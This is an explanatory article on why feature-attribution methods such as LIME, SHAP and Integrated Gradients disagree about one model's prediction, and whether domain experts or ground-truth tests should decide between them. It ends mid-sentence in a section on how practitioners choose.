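# Whether domain experts or ground-truth tests should decide between competing explanations of a model

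## What does it mean for two explanations of one prediction to disagree?

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained AI model and one input and reports what drove the model's output. Lenders and hospitals use such methods because nobody can work out the reasons for a decision by reading the parameters of a neural network or hundreds of decision trees added together. Two methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and whoever ran them has to decide which one to believe. One proposal is to ask a domain expert, someone who knows the model's subject, such as a doctor or a credit analyst. Another is to test the methods on cases where researchers already know the right explanation or, when that isn't possible, to compute a score that stands in for such a test.

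*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu et al., 2025) compares four explanation methods on a single prediction. A neural network had classed a person as diabetic from measurements such as blood glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the four methods, both count the person's glucose in favour of the diagnosis. But SHAP gives BMI a negative number, which counts it against the diagnosis, while Integrated Gradients gives it a positive one.

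A doctor explaining the result to a patient needs a single account of how BMI affected it, and so does a regulator checking the model. Lenders also have a legal reason to need one. Pratama and Tseng (2026) point out in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that rejected applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to know why they were rejected. If a lender blames an applicant's income when the model counted it in the applicant's favour, the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing.

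### Models, features and attributions

A model here is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will default. Each entry of x is a feature, such as an income, a word in a news story, or a pixel of an image. An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a signed number, φ₁ to φ_d. A positive number usually means that the feature pushed this prediction up, a negative number means that it pushed the prediction down, and the size of the number shows how strongly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, add that every additive method compares the prediction with a reference input, whether or not the user notices. The reference input represents the absence of a feature and may be a row of zeros, the average person in the data, or a blurred copy of an image.

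An attribution can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does, or by its plausibility, which is how well it fits what a person already believes about the subject. An attribution can be faithful but implausible without anyone having made a mistake. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, for example, SHAP ranks an applicant's record of past default sixteenth of seventeen inputs. A loan officer would probably find that implausible, since a past default is one of the first things a lender looks for. But the inputs also include an internal loan grade that already reflects the applicant's credit history, and the model can get the information from there. The ranking may therefore be faithful to the model.

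### How six common methods compute their numbers

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which gave the problem its name, compared six explanation methods. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, only need to run the model on chosen inputs. The other four need the model's gradients, so they don't work on models made of decision trees.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a much simpler one. It makes many altered copies z of the input x, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model g to the results, with more weight on copies close to x. Formally, it picks the g that minimises

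Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²),

where π(z) is the weight, σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A typical run, such as those in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses 5,000 altered copies. On ordinary numeric features a coefficient of this kind is a slope: it gives how fast the output rises as the feature rises. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, convert it into a contribution by multiplying it by the distance between the feature's value and its average. The conversion can flip the sign. If a higher income raises the score, and this applicant's income is below average, the slope is positive and the contribution negative.

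**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) rests on a result from game theory that dates from 1953, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its players according to what each one adds. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S keep their actual values and the rest take values from reference inputs. The attribution of feature i is then

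φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is a weight, and its effect is to average that addition over every order in which one could bring in the features. Take an invented credit model with two features. The average default probability is 0.30; with the applicant's debt alone filled in it is 0.60, with the income alone 0.20, and with both 0.40. Debt adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Income adds −0.10 or −0.20, which gives −0.15. The two sum to 0.10, exactly the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average. Since the number of sets doubles with each further feature, software rarely goes through them all. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets, and TreeSHAP uses the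 structure of decision trees as a shortcut.

**The plain gradient** is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input. It is the rate at which the output changes when feature i increases very slightly and all other features stay fixed.

**Gradient times input** multiplies that derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. If a risk score rises by 0.02 with each prior conviction and the defendant has ten, the gradient is 0.02 and gradient times input is 0.20. A feature whose value is zero gets an attribution of zero, however steep the gradient.

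Gradients can differ a lot between nearly identical inputs, so **SmoothGrad** averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. *Uncertainty Gating* used 20 noisy copies; Krishna and colleagues used 200 for images and 500 for text.

**Integrated Gradients** collects gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

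In practice, the software divides the line into steps, often 50 or a few hundred, averages the gradients at those points, and multiplies the average by the feature's change from its baseline value. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), much as SHAP's add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

### What practitioners count as a disagreement

Six lists of numbers for the same prediction will never match exactly, so one needs some idea of which differences matter. To find out, Krishna and colleagues (2022; journal version with some revised figures, 2024) asked people who use the methods. They first held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom already worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. The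 sample is small, and people who routinely run several methods have more chances than most to see a conflict. In a second survey, where about half the participants came from universities, 14 of the 19 who answered the question had encountered disagreements in their daily work.

The interviewees mostly looked for the same things. Twenty-one said the most critical information they got was the set of top features, usually the first five or ten. Nineteen looked at the signs of those features, and 18 looked at their order. Sixteen checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary outranked credit score in a loan decision. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial, where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

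Almost nobody compared the raw sizes, and 24 of the 25 thought they were not directly comparable across methods. They were right. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), for example, SHAP values are in units of probability, while LIME coefficients are in change per standard deviation of the feature. That study rescales the numbers or uses ranks before comparing them.

Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. Four compare only the top k features of each explanation, ranked by magnitude regardless of sign. The other two compare any set of features the user picks. In an invented example, two methods explain why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. The first gives, in order, age (+), prior convictions (+) and length of stay in jail (−). The second gives prior convictions (+), age (−) and sex (+).

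| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.6 |
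| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

Both lists contain age and prior convictions, so the value in the first row is 2/3. Neither feature holds the same position in both lists, and only prior convictions keeps its sign. The last two rows are calculated from a longer ranking, so we assume the first method ranks sex fourth and the second ranks length of stay fourth. Two of the six pairs then change order (age with prior convictions, and length of stay with sex), and four do not.

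So the same two explanations score 0 on one measure and 0.6 on another. Rank agreement gives no credit for a near miss. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that does, which would score the example 4/9, and it showed more agreement on their data. Whether researchers report that methods disagree "strongly" therefore depends largely on which measure they choose. All six measures compare explanations only with each other, so two methods can match perfectly while both misdescribe the model.

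### How much the methods disagreed

The second part of the paper applied the measures to two tables of data, as well as a collection of news texts and a collection of images. For methods that involve random sampling, the researchers increased the number of samples until adding more hardly changed the result, or went well past the recommended number. The conflicts they found are therefore mostly not noise that more samples would have removed.

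The first table was COMPAS, a set of records of American criminal defendants with seven features. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on it to predict the risk score that a commercial program had assigned, and compared the top five features. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but chance alone would produce substantial agreement on both. Two lists of five features drawn from seven must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% on average, just under the 75% below which the researchers call a disagreement non-trivial. Random rankings would also put half of all feature pairs in the same order. Chance does not raise rank correlation in this way, and on that measure 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative values for a number of defendants, meaning that the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions.

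Some pairs of methods disagreed more than others. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair consistently disagreed with both in the second. The first pair reports slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by feature values or distances, which must be part of the reason. The conflicts were at least as strong on the second table, German credit records with 20 features, as on the first, and at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. In a further test on tables of up to 128 features, having more features did not by itself make the disagreement much worse, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest table.

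The methods disagreed more on text, where the model was a recurrent network that sorted news items into four categories, with each word as a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same position in both lists (rank agreement below 0.1). The gradient methods again agreed more with each other; the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. The average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273 for LIME and 0.113 for KernelSHAP.

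On images, agreement between methods ranged from almost complete to almost none. LIME and KernelSHAP, applied to regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.8977 and shared 95% of their top features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, applied to single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely one divides the image. This is possible, but these two figures cannot establish it, because the two comparisons differ in methods as well as in the size of the units. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had also disagreed on COMPAS, which is tabular data.

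These measurements are dated. The image model was ResNet-18, a small network from 2016, and nothing in the study resembles a current system. Newer figures exist, but few measure quite the same thing.

Much recent work on tabular data compares feature rankings that do not both explain a single prediction. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and that LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Those rankings are averages, over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. (Eight out of ten is not far above chance, since two random lists of ten from the model's 17 inputs would share about six.) *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) reports an overlap of between one and four of the top five features, but seems to compare SHAP values for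 a whole class of patients with a LIME explanation for one patient. The lowest figure comes from *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, where no two methods had a rank correlation above 0.11. One of its three methods was permutation importance, which shuffles a feature across the whole test set and records the loss of accuracy. This measures how the feature affects the model's overall performance, so it could differ from an attribution for one patient without conflicting with it.

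*XALIGN* (2026) is a visual tool for comparing explanations. In its case studies, including one on the German credit data, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes assigned different directions or sizes of effect to the same range of a feature's values. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both meant to produce Shapley values.

For images, the direct successor to the earlier study is *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification*, which explains 200 predictions about 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing with three methods. The mean rank correlation was 0.63 between Integrated Gradients and LIME, 0.37 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.22 between LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP, which nearly coincided on image regions in the earlier study, are the furthest apart here. The network and the pictures also differ between the studies, so this does not prove that the size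 of the units explains the change, but it fits that suggestion better than the original contrast did. The results again depend on the measure. By overlap in the most important tenth of the pixels, the closest pair is Integrated Gradients and SHAP, at 34%, where chance would give about 10%.

The largest of the new studies, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), trained two networks to read chest X-rays and explained their findings with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients from a late layer of the network to draw a heatmap over the image. It measured how much each heatmap's attribution concentrates on the chest, then correlated that number between methods. This test is lenient, because two heatmaps can score the same while highlighting different parts of the chest, but the methods still disagreed.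 On the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated fairly well (0.66 to 0.79), while LIME correlated less with either (0.06 to 0.45). On the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP correlated best (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM was the outlier (0.08 to 0.22). A hospital that had learned to discount LIME from the first network would therefore have had no grounds to do so with the second.

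## Why do explanation methods disagree, and is one of them right?

Explanation methods disagree even about a model simple enough to check by hand. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6, the methods from the previous section give five different attributions.

| Method | Reference input | Attribution of x₁ and x₂ | Question behind the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | 3 and 2 | How fast does the output rise if this feature rises slightly? |
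| Gradient times input | (0, 0), implicitly | 6 and 6 | How far would the output fall if this feature went to zero at the present slope? |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 3 and 3 | What is this feature's share of the change from f(0, 0) to f(2, 3)? |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | (0, 3) | 6 and 0 | What is its share of the change from f(0, 3) to f(2, 3)? |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | (2, 0) | 0 and 6 | What is its share of the change from f(2, 0) to f(2, 3)? |

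The slope for x₁ is 3 because x₂ is 3, and the slope for x₂ is 2 because x₁ is 2. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives 6 both times, so the total is double the output. If the reference input is (0, 0), changing one feature has no effect while the other is still 0. Whichever feature changes second is therefore credited with all 6, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 3. If the reference input is (0, 3), x₂ already has its actual value, so the whole change is due to x₁.

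These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they rank the features differently, and changing the reference input again can flip a sign. With (4, 1) as the reference input, where the output is 4, the Shapley values are −4 and 6. The first is negative because x₁ is lower in the input being explained than in the reference input, although raising x₁ would still raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients may have given BMI opposite signs in the diabetes case for the same reason, since a BMI below the average of the data is still far above zero.

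### The choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: the reference input, the path, the value function, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The conservation rule matters only for methods that pass a score backwards through a network, layer by layer. Most of these choices are software defaults, so many users never notice them.

The choice of **reference input** can determine whether a feature appears important. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated an outcome equal to X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₂ averages 2, and trained a network on 2,000 cases. The plain gradient scored X₂ at about 1 in every case, and gradient times input scored it at about 2 on average. Integrated Gradients gave scores similar to gradient times input when the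 reference input was all zeros, but scores centred on zero when it was the average input. Scores based on the zero reference measure what X₂ contributes to the prediction, while those based on the average input measure what it contributes beyond the usual amount.

For images, the reference input is often a single colour. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that regions matching that colour can get low scores even when they are important. It also cites an earlier finding about occlusion, which covers part of an image with a grey square and records the change in the model's output. Changing the size of the square moved the focus of the heatmap.

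SHAP usually compares an input with many reference inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting SHAP value is the average of the Shapley values computed from each reference input separately. If the reference inputs for the product model were (0, 3) and (2, 0), SHAP would average 6 and 0 from the first with 0 and 6 from the second and report 3 and 3, which matches neither comparison.

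**The path** is the route from the reference input to the actual one. For the product model, a route from (0, 0) that raises x₁ first and x₂ second attributes 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero. Raising x₂ first reverses the attributions. Shapley values average the two routes, while Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the inputs. Both methods give the same result for a plain product, but they differ for x₁² × x₂. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, Shapley values split the output equally, while Integrated Gradients attributes two thirds of it to x₁. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being in error, even when they use the same model, input and reference input.

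**The value function** determines how SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown. The interventional version takes their values from the reference inputs, regardless of the known features. The conditional version, which some papers call observational, uses values that tend to occur together with the known ones. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data but plays no part in the model. If both features are 2 for a given input and average 0 across the data, the interventional attributions are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional attributions are 1 for each, because knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output.

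*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the interventional version "true to the model", because it gives credit only to features the model uses, and the conditional version "true to the data", because it accounts for correlations in the data. These common labels come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. A drawback of the interventional version is that it can run the model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

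*GRANITE* (2026), which introduces a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, shows that dependence between features can cause such a conflict even if the model contains no interactions. This dependence may also be why TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP sometimes gave different directions of effect in the *XALIGN* case studies. TreeSHAP has an interventional version and a version that follows the correlations recorded in the trees, and according to Sarpong and Commey, the two give different results whenever features are correlated.

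### Every method as an approximation

The perturbation distribution is the rule for making altered copies of the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) use it in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* to give a general account of why methods disagree. They prove that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the original model in some neighbourhood of the input, as LIME does explicitly. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in what the linear model has to match.

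| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to nothing | Gradients |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | Random noise added | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Gradients |
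| LIME (on/off version) | Features switched off at random, with most weight on copies close to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off at random, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

For the product model, the gradient at (2, 3) corresponds to the linear model 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3). At (2.1, 3.1) this gives 6.5, and the true output is 6.51. At (0, 0) it gives −6, and the true output is 0. The Shapley values of 3 and 3 correspond to a linear model that adds 3 for each feature that is on. This second model is exactly right when both features are on or both are off, and wrong by 3 when only one is on.

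Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve when approximating the original model. Then for every explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. If the original model is linear, d is zero and the bound is trivial. Otherwise no explanation is best everywhere, and asking for the best one only makes sense for a specified neighbourhood.

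An experiment on a neural network that predicts national life expectancy was consistent with this. The researchers altered the features that each method rated least important and recorded how much the prediction changed. The five methods that scale features or switch them off did best when the researchers set the features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

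Han and colleagues still want a way to choose, and they propose that a good method should recover the model whenever the model is linear. On continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the model's weights. The other five fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Koenen and Wright also start from a linear model, but they think an ideal method should return the weight multiplied by the value, and they call plain gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on a prediction. The two groups disagree about whether an explanation should report a slope or a contribution. More facts about the model couldn't settle this, because what the linear model does is already fully known.

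### What an attribution cannot reveal

The no-free-lunch theorem implies only that an explanation fails somewhere. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at the input the user asked about. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. A rejected applicant might ask this about income, and an auditor might ask it about a watermark that they suspect an X-ray model depends on.

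The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In a complete method, the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

There are two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that some reference inputs lie outside the small range the user is asking about. The second is that, whatever the model does inside that range, the models the user considers possible include some that continue this behavior outside it in simple straight pieces. ReLU neural networks of reasonable size, a very common type, satisfy the second assumption.

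Under these assumptions, one can pick any behaviour of the feature within the range and, independently, any number at all. The class will contain a model that behaves in that way and gives the feature that number as its attribution. It follows that for any test that uses only the attribution to tell two behaviours apart,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where each rate is taken for the model on which the test does worst. Tossing a coin achieves the same.

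Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the reference input and 1 at the actual input. Completeness then fixes the feature's attribution at 1. But as the feature rises from its reference value to its actual value, the output could climb steadily to 1, or it could reach 2 halfway along and then fall to 1. If the feature is income and the output is an approval score, the attribution is the same in both cases, but a further rise in income would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second.

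The result therefore rules out two common inferences: that a positive attribution means a higher value would raise the output, and that a zero attribution means the feature doesn't matter. It doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates anything. It also doesn't show that methods must disagree with each other, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way. The result doesn't apply to linear models, because their attributions do identify their behaviour. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient either, since Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient answers the question perfectly if the change is small enough.

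Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a negative result for gradients too. They call an explanation informative if adding it to the prediction leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope at one point puts almost no limit on its behavior nearby. SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree is shallow or that the slopes and curvature are small. This is compatible with the gradient's success in the earlier paper, which held only for very small changes.

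Theorems about every possible model might not matter for the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The networks were small, and testing small changes favours methods that only use the model's behaviour near the input, although a rejected applicant would ask about small changes too.

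A user can find out whether a model reacts to a feature without an attribution, by changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this would take in a hypothetical case with ten watermark pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of the models that react to the watermark, with no false alarms.

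### Two kinds of ground truth

Judging which explanation is right requires something to compare them with. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth. Ground truth about the data is the set of features that determine the outcome in the world, such as whatever makes borrowers default. Ground truth about the model is the set of features that determine the model's output, whether or not they are sensible. If an X-ray model predicts pneumonia from a hospital's mark on the film, the mark is part of the ground truth about the model but not about the data, and a faithful explanation has to highlight it.

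For a deployed model, ground truth about the data is normally missing because nobody knows the full process that produced the outcomes. A bank, for example, trains a model on past records because it doesn't know exactly why its customers default. Conditional SHAP doesn't supply this ground truth, despite the label "true to the data". It accounts for correlations between features, but it still explains the model's output, and correlations alone don't show what caused the outcome.

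Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain why ground truth about a model is hard to measure on real data, even though the model's owner can run it as often as they like. They define a feature's true contribution as the change in output when one removes it. But a model needs a value in every field, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another, and the altered input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The change in output then partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

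The answer also depends on the replacement value. In the product model, replacing each feature separately with 0 gives contributions of 6 and 6, while replacing each with 1 gives 3 and 4. We know the complete formula, so we can tell that both features matter and how any given change affects the output, but not how many points of the 6 belong to x₁. An attribution is supposed to provide that number, so even with perfect knowledge of a model, there is a right answer only once someone has chosen the comparison.

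### Equally accurate models with different explanations

One method can also produce conflicting explanations when applied to several models that predict equally well. Here the conflict arises because the models are different functions, and each explanation may be faithful to its own model.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction get different SHAP explanations. It used 24 datasets and five kinds of model, four built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and one linear (logistic regression). It kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the total, and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model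 and logistic regression.

The differences often affect the features that people look at first. On the COMPAS records, the most important feature in a high-risk rating was prior convictions for XGBoost, with 38% of the weight, and age for logistic regression, with 42%. On census data about income, at least one of the top three features differed in 199 of 200 cases. Sex was regularly in the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so the result of a discrimination audit could depend on which model the auditor examined.

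Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. A linear model cannot represent an interaction such as x₁ × x₂, so its attribution for x₁ is the same whatever x₂ is, and more training data would not change that. This is plausible, but the figures probably overstate the effect. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the explanation methods. When the study applied LIME to all the models on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's own linear approximation, which is also possible. The models also differed slightly in accuracy (79% for logistic regression and 82 to 83% for the others), and two models can put a case in the same class with quite different probabilities.

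A control experiment compared XGBoost with itself under different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1 every time. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that models of the same type agree. It more likely means that the models were identical despite the different seeds. XGBoost and the closely related LightGBM reached only 0.73, and two neural networks of the same type averaged 0.55.

When two features are nearly copies of each other, such conflicts are unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper on correlated features, considers a class of models in which one good model relies more on the first feature and another relies more on the second. It proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models, and put every pair of features in order, because a faithful ranking has to change between the models. The paper gives up the third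 property by averaging the attributions over many good models and letting the two features tie. This average is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the data, but it would not faithfully describe the one model that rejected an applicant, since that model may well have used only one of the two features.

### Which conflicts are errors?

There are two ways to read a conflict between methods. One method may be wrong, or both may be right about different questions.

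Some conflicts do come from errors. If KernelSHAP ranks the features differently each time it runs with the same settings, it has too few samples. Integrated Gradients can go wrong if it takes too few steps along its path. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output is 1 − e^(−5x), and x goes from 0 to 1. The correct attribution is 0.993, but a single step that uses the gradient at the endpoint gives 0.034. Anyone can catch this mistake by checking whether the attributions add up to the change in output, as they should. Other errors are in the method itself. Guided backpropagation, an older heatmap method, produces much the same picture after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, so the picture can't show what the network learned.

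These errors explain few of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured on COMPAS, most of which were not sampling noise. The clearest pattern in those conflicts is a split between methods that report slopes and methods that report contributions, and this split fits the second reading.

Koenen and Wright repeated a comparison on the same data and found more agreement than the rankings suggest. Except for the plain-gradient methods, the methods' attributions for any one feature rose and fell together across defendants, even though the methods ranked a single defendant's features differently. Changing the reference input would produce this pattern in a linear model, because it shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every person. This leaves the correlation unchanged but can reorder the features. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the disagreement comes from how the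 methods measure an effect rather than from differences in quality.

Many conflicts don't clearly fit either reading. LIME and SHAP, for instance, usually differ in their altered copies, weights and sampling error at the same time. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and reference inputs, and finally measuring the sampling error against a longer run. Only a conflict that remains after these checks would count as real. They add that a conflict between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model, which is slightly overstated. In the example above, the gradient of 0.034 and the correct attribution of 0.993 are both accurate, and the gap between them shows that the model's output has levelled off.

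Two methods can both be right without both being useful to the person asking. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision, the lender can find out by running the model again with that income. A SHAP value presented as the answer may be wrong even if the software computed it correctly. If the applicant asks how much their income counted against them, the answer depends on whether the lender compares them with the average applicant or with one who was only just approved, and nothing in the model determines which comparison is right.

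## Why ask a domain expert, and what does the expert's verdict measure?

The model alone doesn't determine which comparison a user needs, so it seems natural to show the conflicting explanations to a domain expert and keep the one the expert thinks is right.

Researchers let domain experts choose between competing explanations more often than they defend the idea that experts should choose. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a published criterion that comes close to this idea: an explanation should resemble what a human expert would choose as the correct rationale. But the criterion is for judging one explanation at a time, and the review classifies it under plausibility. Other studies let experts choose. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), five of the ten software experts preferred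 LIME to SHAP because it was clear and easy to use. In *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), most of the educators trusted SHAP for one course and LIME for another.

Other works recommend consulting experts only in passing. *XALIGN* treats a conflict between methods as a sign that an analyst should investigate before accepting an explanation or acting on the prediction, but it does not give the analyst the final decision. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, recommend using expert knowledge to put attributions in context, so that users are less confused when parts of an explanation seem to contradict each other. None of these works argues at length that an expert's choice should settle a conflict between methods, so the best case for the proposal has to combine arguments from several sources.

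### What an expert can contribute

Experts can spot impossible claims. A cardiologist would object to an attribution that uses a blood pressure of zero as its reference input, because no living patient has one. A loan officer would object if a bankruptcy counted in an applicant's favour. Bank regulators already rely on this kind of objection. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that under American guidance the business units that use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense. Such an objection is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation.

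Experts also know which errors are serious. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical AI, treats clinical relevance as a separate criterion from plausibility. To be clinically relevant, an explanation should address the critical aspects of the medical task and help clinicians make informed decisions. Two heatmaps may differ over a region that doesn't affect treatment, and the engineer who produced them probably wouldn't know this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models give of their own answers, criticizes researchers who measure plausibility for usually ignoring expertise. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed that experts should judge explanations within the task, and that laypeople should judge only more general qualities.

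Another argument for asking the expert is that they are responsible for the decision. A doctor who acts on a model's diagnosis should not have to rely on an explanation they find absurd. This argument applies better to medicine than to banking. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the international standards for models that calculate a bank's required capital place ultimate responsibility on the board and senior management, not on the analyst who would recognise an odd explanation. Responsibility is also a reason to give someone authority over a decision, not evidence that they can tell which explanation is accurate.

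Finally, experts are available even when the right explanation isn't known. Nobody has a list of the features that a deployed model really uses, but a hospital can ask a radiologist to judge an explanation. Yet the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points out that without a known right explanation, clinicians have no principled basis for choosing between competing heatmaps.

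### How practitioners choose at present

The expert proposal looks better when compared with what people do now. In their second survey, Krishna and colleagues asked the 25 participants to choose between conflicting explanations. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of predictions by the COMPAS neural network. The researchers picked pairs that disagreed strongly and told participants to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk. Participants who saw any disagreement between the two explanations could choose one or answer that it depends, and then had to give their reasons.

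They often declined to choose, but when they did choose they tended to favour the same methods. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0%. The reasons fell mainly into three groups:

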